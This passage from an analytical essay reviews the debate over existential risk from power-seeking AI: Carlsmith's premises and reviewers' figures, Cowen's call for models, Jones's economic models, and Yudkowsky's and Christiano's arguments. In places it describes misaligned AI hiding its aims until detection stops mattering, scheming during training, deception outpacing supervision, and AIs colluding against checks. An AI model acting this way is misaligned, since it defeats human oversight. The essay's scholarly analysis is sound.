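These increases are only an illustration, since Carlsmith gave a new total without new figures for the premises. He also said little about his reasons. In the talk he worried that having many premises had lowered his estimate. He gave another hint in his replies to *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a review by Nate Soares of MIRI. There he was considering a higher figure for Disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed. So Barnett, who couldn't tell why the estimate had risen, could have found out which premises' figures had changed but not much about why.

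### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews with a table of the reviewers' probabilities. Four reviewers were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Most of the others worked on AI safety, governance or forecasting, and two were anonymous: a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Carlsmith reported their combined figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

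These reviewers don't represent expert opinion in general, but they make a good test of the format, because if stating an argument formally helps people find where they disagree, that should be visible in their figures. The table gives percentages. Each reviewer gave their own overall figure, which need not be the product of the others.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
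|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
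| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares isn't in the table because he mostly answered a shorter version of the argument, to which he gave a probability of 77% or more. The computer scientist gave an overall probability below 0.001%, but some of the answers behind it are unclear.

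Wallace and the software engineer both put the risk at 2%, but for very different reasons, which the total alone doesn't show. Wallace thought APS systems probably wouldn't be feasible by 2070. With Carlsmith's figure for Timelines, Wallace's total would be about 11%. The engineer was nearly sure they would be feasible, but expected people to notice and fix problems before they did a trillion dollars of damage. With Carlsmith's figure for High-impact failures, the engineer's total would be about 15%. Fast progress in AI ought to worry Wallace a good deal but the engineer hardly at all.

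The reviewers disagreed most about the disempowerment premise, with estimates from under 1% to 95%. The superforecasters put it at 5%, an eighth of Carlsmith's 40%, even though they gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises, including that people would have strong reasons to build such systems and trouble making them safe.

Carlsmith and Soares debated that premise. Soares called Covid a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bet that governments still wouldn't end gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He expected them to waste a warning about AI too. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people, he could readily imagine research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building. Soares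 granted that this might be enough, but doubted that such an attack would happen, because few systems could do so much damage without also being able to kill everyone. By this point the two are disagreeing about how suddenly AI abilities increase, a much narrower question than whether AI will destroy humanity.

Some disagreements are spread across several premises. Multiplying Kokotajlo's figures gives about 44% and multiplying Garfinkel's gives about 0.4%, a difference of more than a hundredfold, yet they differ by no more than fivefold on any one premise. Even if they agreed on Alignment difficulty, where the gap is widest, their results would still be about twentyfold apart. A critic and a proponent in this position shouldn't expect one decisive argument to resolve their disagreement.

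Estimates for the last premise differed surprisingly widely. Carlsmith had barely discussed it and gave it 95%, but the superforecasters gave it 40% and Aschenbrenner 50%. Aschenbrenner suspected that AI systems humans could no longer correct would have values that were only slightly off, and might even be better than human values. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a question of ethics and was reluctant to defer to forecasters about it.

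The superforecasters didn't change Carlsmith's mind much on the rest either. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust their track record when the questions were about events decades away, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He did lower his confidence somewhat, reasoning that if higher figures from them would have raised his estimate, lower ones had to reduce it.

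### Whether six premises make the number too small

Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% and thought it was far higher. He objected partly to the method, because somebody who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%. Six such premises give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected the number of premises.

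Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low figure may have been reasonable at the time, but faults Silver's estimates for the later stages. Silver had given Trump at best even odds at each of the last two, or at most 25% for both together. By late March Trump had passed the first four, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance. A candidate who gets through four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and Silver's estimates for the last two should have reflected that.

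A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all builders are unreliable and miss any given deadline 90% of the time, while the other half miss only 10%. A customer who knows nothing about their builder should think each of three deadlines 50% likely to slip, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5% for all three. But a builder who misses the first deadline is probably one of the unreliable ones, so the chance of missing the second is 82%, and after two misses the chance of a third is 89%:

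0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.36

The correct answer is nearly three times the careless one. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's main rule, which is to multiply conditional probabilities like these rather than unconditional ones. Carlsmith's figures are conditional, so he formally follows the rule. But he may not have fully imagined the worlds in which the earlier premises had come true, a danger he lists himself. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this check is weak, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

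Soares gave the premises of the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in all. When he tried the six-premise version off the cuff, he got 69%. Splitting the argument lowered his estimate even though he was on his guard against that effect, but the eight-point drop was much smaller than the 72-point gap between him and Carlsmith. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times the product of their median figures for the premises, which suggests that splitting has a proportionally larger effect at low probabilities. The comparison is rough, because the product of a group's medians needn't match what any member thinks.

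Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be split up, because compressing it into one step hides how much it assumes. He thought his own argument needed at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. Where a common cause links the premises, he preferred to make that cause a premise too, so that people could argue about it.

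Soares suggested splitting survival into separate conditions as well. In his example, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is good at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. So the habit of giving each condition a moderate probability, which led to a small risk when catastrophe was split up, leads to a large one here. Soares was illustrating the form of the argument and didn't endorse the figures.

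Carlsmith's premises are together sufficient for catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the risk. The product for Soares's three conditions is a maximum for the chance of survival only if survival requires all three. Carlsmith doubted that it does, since people might manage with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity were certain to survive with all three conditions and had a 30% chance otherwise, its overall chance would be 46%, about double Soares's product.

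Listing many routes to disaster can also make an estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a true probability of 1% each add up to 10%, but someone who guesses 3% for each will get 30%. Either way of dividing the question can bias the estimate, which is a good reason to try both. A proponent who only accuses Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy hasn't yet given a reason to think any of his figures is wrong.

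### Whether the premises have enough support

Thorstad, by contrast, objects that Carlsmith's estimate is too high. He puts the overall probability at about one in five million, mainly because he gives Alignment difficulty 0.1% and Disempowerment 0.5%. He asked for a clearer account of what planning and strategic awareness involve, doubted that disempowerment would be permanent, and wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence.

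That last request matters because Carlsmith's version of the thesis is strong. In his talk he said, roughly, that if a system's objectives lead it to misbehave in some situation, that strongly suggests it would also seek power there. Writing about the report in 2023, Thorstad distinguished the claim that an agent with more power would be more likely to achieve its goals, which is true of almost any agent, from the claim that the agent will actually try to get that power. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because trying has downsides and may fail. For example, most shopkeepers would find it useful to control the town council, but few stand for election.

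Carlsmith gave his audience three reasons to believe the thesis. First, particular kinds of power, such as money, energy or staying in existence, would each serve many objectives. Second, humans have objectives, and they like money. Third, the researcher Alex Turner has shown mathematically that, for a large class of objectives, the best course leads through states that keep more options open. Most of this supports the claim that power is useful, which Thorstad hardly disputes. The human example bears on whether agents pursue power, but Levinstein observed in his review that humans aren't especially power-seeking.

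Carlsmith gives a better answer in the report, where he writes that a misaligned system may behave well for a long time because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk of detection, and then stop once it is. He accepts that the risks of seeking power matter, and predicts that they will fall as systems become more capable or the world becomes more disordered. This answer needs its own evidence and makes good behaviour today harder to interpret, but it addresses the gap between finding power useful and trying to get it.

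Like Thorstad, Garfinkel was sceptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith states it, and thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. He gave Alignment difficulty 15%, which is a natural figure for someone who finds the supporting argument weak. Thorstad's 0.1% needs more support, because being 99.9% sure that a claim is false requires reasons to think it false. One such reason might be that very specific predictions about distant technology nearly always fail. Carlsmith shared this concern, and wrote that his whole picture seemed like "a very specific way things could go".

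### How much of the demand the report meets

For a critic who wants numbered premises, defined terms and a conclusion, the report is close to ideal. Carlsmith gives reasons for and against each of the middle premises. The main omission is Timelines, which he leaves to other work. The report is long, though, at around fifty pages before the references. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith announced an edition less than half as long for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume. The shorter edition puts the risk at more than 10%. Thorstad, the reviewer who had given the lowest estimate of the risk, is one of the volume's three editors.

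It is less clear whose argument it is. Carlsmith presented the draft as his personal view, not Open Philanthropy's, but others treated it as more than that. The Alignment Newsletter (2021), a digest of alignment research, described it as an investigation of the classic AI risk argument, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table matching its own claims to Carlsmith's premises. This makes it a fair candidate for a representative statement. But Barnett suspected that people with much higher estimates might have different reasons, and Soares did. He preferred his own, broader idea of which systems are dangerous, and he relied on the possibility that a small improvement in an AI's reasoning could suddenly let it, for example, design machines that kill everyone. Carlsmith had deliberately put less weight on sudden jumps. A critic who showed that societies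 usually correct problems that grow slowly would have answered much of Carlsmith's case but very little of Soares's.

Even so, Soares could go through Carlsmith's premises, give a figure for each and explain why his were higher. Thorstad could do the same and explain why his were lower. The premises work well as questions for any proponent or critic, including those who would never accept the report as a statement of their own view.

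Carlsmith's report treated it as uncertain how often a system would pretend to be better aligned than it is. He then wrote *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines at length whether AI systems will do this during training in order to gain power later. In a May 2023 essay, he also considered people who grow more worried every time a company releases a better model. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they could see it coming, they should have been more worried already, because a reasonable person doesn't expect to raise their own estimate. Somebody at 5% should think it no more than 50% likely that good evidence will ever bring them to 10%, and no more than 10% likely that it will bring them to 50%. Carlsmith's own rise from 5% to just over 10% is therefore unremarkable by itself, and critics can check this only because he published a dated estimate.

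## Tyler Cowen's demand for a mathematical model

Readers of Carlsmith's report can adjust his probabilities and see how the total changes, but each probability is a judgement that he didn't calculate from anything measurable. The economist Tyler Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University and writes the blog Marginal Revolution, explained the stricter approach he wanted in the EconTalk podcast episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (15 May 2023).

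Cowen had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end". As far as he could tell, people had discussed the subject seriously for some 20 years without producing one. With COVID and climate change, he said, anyone can look at the models, decide whether they like them and see how they do against data. He said people worried about AI instead wrote very long pieces online that "stack arguments vertically" and make readers anxious. He invited them to show their models and discuss the assumptions. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* transcribes the passage.

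The simplest epidemic models show what he meant. They divide a population into those who can still catch a disease, those who have it and those who have recovered, and their equations give the rate at which people move from one group to the next. Researchers estimate how many others each patient infects, calculate how many people will fall ill, and compare the forecast with hospital records a few weeks later. These models calculate the number of cases, whereas Carlsmith's report uses the chance that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage as one of its inputs.

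Cowen was asking for assumptions written so that other people can calculate with them, and for a test against data. Proponents can always supply the assumptions, but whether they can supply a test depends on what they have been able to observe so far.

### What proponents offered

Some LessWrong readers were surprised that Cowen knew of no models. They named Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models of when powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it will then improve, David Roodman's model of runaway economic growth, and Robin Hanson's older work on automation. Another reader pointed out that none of these includes the step in which AI kills people. Somebody offered a line of game theory for that step, saying that an agent with advanced technology and the wrong goals kills you. But much of what critics dispute is whether AI systems will be agents of that kind. A commenter also mentioned Carlsmith's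 report, but doubted that Cowen would like it.

Joe Brenton had opened a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge, by 15 October 2023, that somebody had developed an actual mathematical model. This made Cowen the only judge and counted his silence as a no, so traders were betting more on his reaction than on the quality of any model. Brenton thought that a model from MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), posted on LessWrong, might settle the question. MTAIR assigns conditional probabilities to the steps of the AI risk case, as Carlsmith did.

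Samuel Dylan Martin argued that MTAIR was plausibly what Cowen wanted. Equations can help with technical questions, such as when sufficiently capable systems will exist. To predict how governments and companies will behave, analysts consult experts or run wargames, as they do when assessing the risk of a war over Taiwan. No equation predicts whether a particular government will decide to build a nuclear bomb, even though physicists can model fission. Even the COVID models combined the mathematics of contagion with guesses about how the public would respond.

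Martin is right that no one should expect equations for everything. But Cowen most doubts the step from a misaligned AI to a catastrophe, and that is one of the steps MTAIR leaves to expert judgement. A commenter replied that an economist would want to see the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves, and what happens when they all act on them. The commenter didn't think a survey of experts could replace that.

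One reader built a small model of the missing step, in which AI systems become better aligned until their skill at deception overtakes people's ability to supervise them, and then alignment collapses. The modeller sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That is fair, because the result depends on how fast the modeller assumes deception and supervision improve. Still, researchers can use the model to see which two rates to measure.

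A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Tyler Cowen's challenge* objects to the demand by comparing it to asking, ten million years ago, for a tested mathematical model of the claim that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. Anyone making the case would have had to tell speculative stories about chimpanzees' descendants inventing weapons.

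The comparison shows that a claim can be true even when nobody could have a tested model of it. It does less to show that the sloths should have believed the claim. Someone could have told them an equally good story about the descendants of parrots, and without a test they would have had trouble choosing between the two. Proponents therefore still need some way to show that their story is true, as the one about chimpanzees was.

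Another commenter offered $300 for a narrower model, of how much more capable a system becomes as it puts more resources into improving itself. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, which translates a program into a form that a computer can run, can also help improve itself, but nobody expects it to improve explosively. The commenter wanted a model that shows which kinds of curve lead to explosive growth and compares them with measurements of how AI improves with more computing power. As a sanity check, the model mustn't imply that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982. Such a model would meet both halves of Cowen's request for one important step in the argument, the step where Chalmers had suspected diminishing returns.

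One reader thought that modelling anything so uncertain would be a "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen had invoked two months before the podcast. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) wrote that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radical new technology, and that at some point one's "inner Hayekian" has to take over from the worrying. If he is right, no model could have satisfied him, as he could have known before he asked. He could reply that people who claim to foresee a catastrophe should show their working, even if he doubts that anyone can foresee one.

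### The models that economists have built

Eleven days after the episode came out, the Stanford economist Chad Jones presented a model of AI and human extinction at Markus' Academy (2023), a lecture series run from Princeton. Given the timing, he was probably not answering Cowen. Jones (2023) set out the full model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

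Jones imagines a planner who decides on humanity's behalf how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it makes people about 10% richer and carries some risk of killing everyone. The planner should continue as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. For the United States he puts it at six, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With growth of 10%, the planner breaks even at a risk of about 1.7% a year. If the risk is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on. If it is 1%, the planner runs the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

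How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists assume instead that well-being has a ceiling. In one version, Americans are now at 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of wealth could take them past 7. The planner then stops after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction to make people 57% richer.

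Jones also considers a case in which all the risk comes when humanity adopts the AI, and an AI that doesn't kill everyone brings unlimited wealth at once. With the ceiling at 7, that future is worth 350 units of well-being on Jones's assumptions. A future without AI, in which consumption grows by 2% a year, is worth 325. The planner therefore adopts the AI only if the chance of survival is above 325/350, which means refusing any risk above 7.1%. If the AI also halves the death rate, a successful future is worth 467 units, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 30%.

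The table gives the highest extinction risk, in per cent, that the planner would accept. Economists use γ for how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (slow) | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 2 (fast) | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 (faster) | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

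Jones derives these limits by assuming a level of risk, and he calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". His equations don't include a training process, goals or deception, and they would be the same if the danger came from an asteroid. He models how to respond to a given chance that AI will end the world, but not how AI would end it, which is what Cowen had asked.

The limits are still useful, because readers can use them to judge how accurately they need to know the risk. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% is almost exactly at the limit for γ = 2 with fast growth and no medical progress. His later estimate of more than 10% is well above that limit, but it may be far below the 29% limit that applies if AI halves the death rate. The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and his figure allows for the chance that nobody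 builds such systems by 2070. But it suggests that two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they expect different amounts of medical progress.

Critics of the model can also say exactly what they would change. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that the model leaves out digital people and the immense future in space that extinction would rule out, and therefore accepts too much risk. Jones himself points out that his planner can't wait until researchers have made the AI safer, although many proponents of a pause want it for that purpose. He also points out that the planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject.

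Some of the model's results are surprising enough to make a reader recheck its assumptions. If death rates stay the same, caring more about future generations makes the planner more cautious, as expected. With unlimited wealth and γ = 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones gives the future more weight. But if AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%. In this model longer lives also mean a larger population, and the planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive. A reader who finds it absurd to accept a 91% chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives has a reason to doubt this way of adding up well-being, which they might never have noticed in an essay.

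Economists have since asked how much money the danger would justify spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with a rough calculation of spending on safety as a share of consumption:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

The first 0.01 means that if people spend 1% more on safety, the risk falls by 0.01% of its size. The other 0.01 is a 1% risk of extinction. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, about $10 million, divided by a year's consumption. In a fuller version, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP. The risk of extinction is again an input. Like the other inputs, it is a plausible starting point, not a measurement, so Jones tries wide ranges for all of them. In most of the cases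 he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if nobody cares about future generations.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to describing how a catastrophe would happen. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They expect competition to push people into handing decisions over to AI, because a firm that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. They also appeal to instrumental convergence, but they argue for all this in prose, citing Bostrom, Cotra, and Yudkowsky and Soares. Their two research questions are how much risk a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. In the April 2026 version, they conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in safety, and that a planner who can't remove the risk entirely may prefer not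 to develop such AI at all.

Cowen's claim that there wasn't a single model was slightly too strong even in 2023. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, modelled economic growth and existential risk in general. But he too assumed how the risk responds to growth and to spending on safety. Economists have now published respectable models of how to respond to an AI catastrophe, but the claim that one might happen comes from outside those models.

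### Shifting the burden of proof

Cowen's demand puts the burden of proof on proponents. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, describe a common idea of this burden, that one party must prove its claim or the opposing view wins by default. People who accept this idea have a strong incentive to place the burden on somebody else. CAUL OER Collective's *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a pesticide manufacturer that keeps selling its product and says it is safe because nobody has shown otherwise. The manufacturer has offered no evidence for its own claim. This is burden-shifting, in which a speaker who owes reasons for a claim instead demands reasons against it.

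Both sides of the AI debate can shift the burden of proof. Someone who warns of catastrophe does it by saying "prove that superintelligence will be safe" instead of giving reasons to expect danger. Critics do it when they conclude that there will be no catastrophe because nobody has a model of one. Cowen's request for a model on EconTalk doesn't shift the burden in itself, but it would if he treated the lack of a model as evidence of safety.

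Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it!*, complain that people often misapply the burden of proof or use it as a rhetorical trick. They distinguish an evidential burden from a prudential one. The evidential burden concerns what to believe and depends on how probable a claim was before anyone offered evidence. The prudential burden concerns what to do and depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Hotel guests who hear a fire alarm at night usually go outside, although most alarms are false. They don't need to believe there is a fire, because losing an hour of sleep would do them so much less harm than staying in a burning building.

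A person can therefore think the case for AI risk is unproven and still want precautions, or think it is fairly likely to be right and still oppose a particular law. Jones's limits quantify the prudential burden. With γ = 2, fast growth and no medical progress, someone who wants to stop AI altogether has to show that the risk of extinction is above 4.9%. They don't have to show that extinction is likely, but saying "we can't rule it out" isn't enough.

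### Extraordinary claims and particular proofs

Critics often add that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* quotes the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who wrote in 1987 that "the more extraordinary a claim, the heavier is the burden of proof demanded". The arithmetic of probability supports him. If a claim starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises that chance to only about 1 in 100. Reaching even odds would take evidence about a thousand times as likely. Truzzi also thought that a true sceptic regards such a claim as unproved, not disproved.

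The maxim is sound, but it can't be used to work out how extraordinary the AI risk case is. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers two ways to estimate the starting probability. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions and none has killed everyone, which suggests a figure near 0%. More intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a figure near 100%. Alexander argues that choosing between such comparisons takes as much argument as the original question. Neither comparison fits AI well, since past inventions didn't pursue goals and Homo habilis didn't design its successor.

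Yudkowsky had written an essay in 2010 about people who demand one specific kind of evidence. According to its title, they are entitled to arguments but not to "that particular proof". Missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that it should have been available if the claim were true. For instance, a doctor who says that a new drug will prevent heart attacks in old age can't yet produce 80-year-olds who have taken it since they were 40, but patients can ask for trials on blood pressure and an explanation of how the drug works. A commenter on *Demands for Particular Proof Appendices*, a supplement to the essay, called this good epistemology but expected it to persuade very few people.

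Yudkowsky's rule answers half of Cowen's request well, because a model of human extinction tested on past extinctions wouldn't exist in 2023 even if the danger were real. It doesn't answer the other half, the request for assumptions that others can calculate with, because proponents could have written those down at any time. But their failure to do so is poor evidence about the danger. People can model imaginary dangers as easily as real ones, so the lack of a model mostly reflects the habits of the people who write about the subject.

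### From "uncertain" to "safe"

Alexander's post, which came before the podcast, answered Cowen's essay of March 2023. He accused Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, he argued, nobody would know what was going to happen, and that would not be reassuring. Killing everyone might be only one of a hundred things the aliens could do, but that wouldn't make the danger 1%, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely. Cowen had called the risk from AI only a "distant possibility", which could mean almost anything. Alexander gave his own estimate, 33%, and asked for Cowen's.

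The accusation is partly fair. Cowen wrote that under radical uncertainty "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and that one more distant possibility shouldn't impress anyone. But many different scenarios could lead to human extinction, so it can be likely even if each of them is improbable. Cowen also predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. That is also a forecast about a radical technology, and he gave no model for it.

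Alexander's own rule also has a problem. He says someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. For the starship, this would mean a 50% chance each of the aliens killing everyone, trading for uranium and flying on to Venus, which adds up to 150%. Neither writer can get a probability from uncertainty alone, so both need the kind of reasons Cowen was asking for.

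Cowen also gave reasons besides uncertainty for going ahead with AI. He imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that staying on the ground wasn't an option, since the calm of recent decades was ending anyway. He argued that if America stopped, it might face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

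Jones's arithmetic shows how much this could matter. His planner removes the whole risk by refusing the AI. Suppose instead that refusing removes only half the risk, because other countries carry on, and that the refusing country gets none of the benefits. In the example with unlimited wealth and the ceiling at 7, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 7.1% to about 13%. A proponent could answer that a treaty would remove much more than half. The dispute would then be about treaties, and both sides could draw on some history.

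Cowen's position is most persuasive when it concerns restrictions. According to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks the worriers are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain. New powers over computing can outlast the danger that justified them, and delaying medical progress would lead to deaths. The prudential burden covers these harms too, so people who want restrictions have to do more than show that extinction would be terrible. They also need to say how likely it is, how much their law would reduce the risk, and what harm the law would do. A model is a good way to do this because a critic can change one number and see whether the case for the law still holds.

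In 2026 Cowen signed a statement on AI with hundreds of other economists, AI researchers and people from the technology industry. Ryan Bourne summarised it on a podcast from the libertarian Cato Institute. The signatories agree that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that it could bring great wealth but also displace many workers. They want economists and policymakers to act now to understand the economic effects, and to build "incentives, guardrails and institutions" that steer AI to benefit society. None of this is about extinction or loss of control, so Cowen didn't concede the AI risk case by signing.

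Bourne's guest, the economist John Cochrane, responded to the statement much as Cowen had responded to the worriers. He said that anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure and show how regulation would fix it, and complained that the signatories had done neither. He also criticized one of the fields that Cowen had held up as an example on EconTalk, saying that economists' research on what climate change will do to the economy in a hundred years was of "extraordinarily low quality".

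## Lists of reasons in place of one argument

Cowen's complaint about long posts that stack up arguments fits *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) better than most texts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's list has about 8,000 words and 43 numbered items, plus three preliminary points. In the first nine items, he argues that the problem is deadly and that nobody can avoid it by building only weak systems. The next 27 are mostly technical reasons why engineers will fail to give a powerful AI safe goals, or to notice that they have failed. In the last seven, he criticises AI safety researchers and the world's lack of a plan.

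Yudkowsky opens his list by explaining that he had failed several times to write something well organised, because people arrive with different ideas about why humanity would survive, and each wants their own idea answered first. Some get "loudly upset" if he starts elsewhere. He gave up and published "a poorly organized list of individual rants", which he thought slightly better than publishing nothing.

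This explains why no order suits everybody, but an author can still mark what each reason is meant to support. Cooks also disagree about the best order for a cookbook, but they can still see which ingredients belong to which dish.

The list also leaves out part of the argument. Yudkowsky assumes readers already accept instrumental convergence and orthogonality, the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind. He tells anyone who doesn't know these ideas, or doesn't see why they are true, to find a different introduction. That is reasonable advice for a beginner but a poor answer to people like Thorstad and Garfinkel, who knew about instrumental convergence when they reviewed Carlsmith's report and doubted it anyway.

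MIRI later published a revised version that briefly explains both ideas. It keeps the first 36 items, turns the last seven into ordinary prose, and opens with a two-line "basic argument" that people will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves, and that this seems very dangerous. Those lines are easy to remember, but the second is the conclusion, and the reasons for it come further down. Someone else found the original longer and less organised than they would have liked, so they posted *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, which rearranges the points under new headings.

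### How other safety researchers answered

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky within weeks. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, the latter "mostly stated without argument". Christiano also warns of AI catastrophe, and his first point of agreement is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He objects mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence and reasoning.

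One of Christiano's objections concerns the "first critical try". Yudkowsky holds that engineers must get alignment right the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again. Christiano agrees, but he thinks Yudkowsky often shifts from this claim to another, that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before that moment. Somebody's first parachute jump has to go right, but engineers can test parachutes with sandbags first. Yudkowsky is equivocating if his conclusion needs the claim about experiments and his readers have granted only the claim about the first try. In the list itself, he does allow that weaker systems will yield "all sorts of information", but he argues separately that much of it won't carry over to stronger ones, and he needs to defend that argument.

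Christiano finds a similar problem in Yudkowsky's writing on using AIs to check one another. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to collude. Christiano answers that developers could train AIs to compete, for example by selecting those that raise good objections to other AIs' proposals. To rule this out, Yudkowsky has to show both that the AIs would cooperate and that such training wouldn't produce useful checks. Christiano complains that moving back and forth between these claims obscures "the actual structure of the argument". Chalmers, who knew the subject less well, made much the same complaint a year later.

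Christiano thought most of these arguments had never appeared in a form that people could examine carefully. He thought those who consider Yudkowsky's position important should learn the arguments well enough to write them down. He also doubted that the list had any special status. His centre's report on a single technical problem describes at least ten difficulties that he considered just as severe, and the list covers only about half of them.

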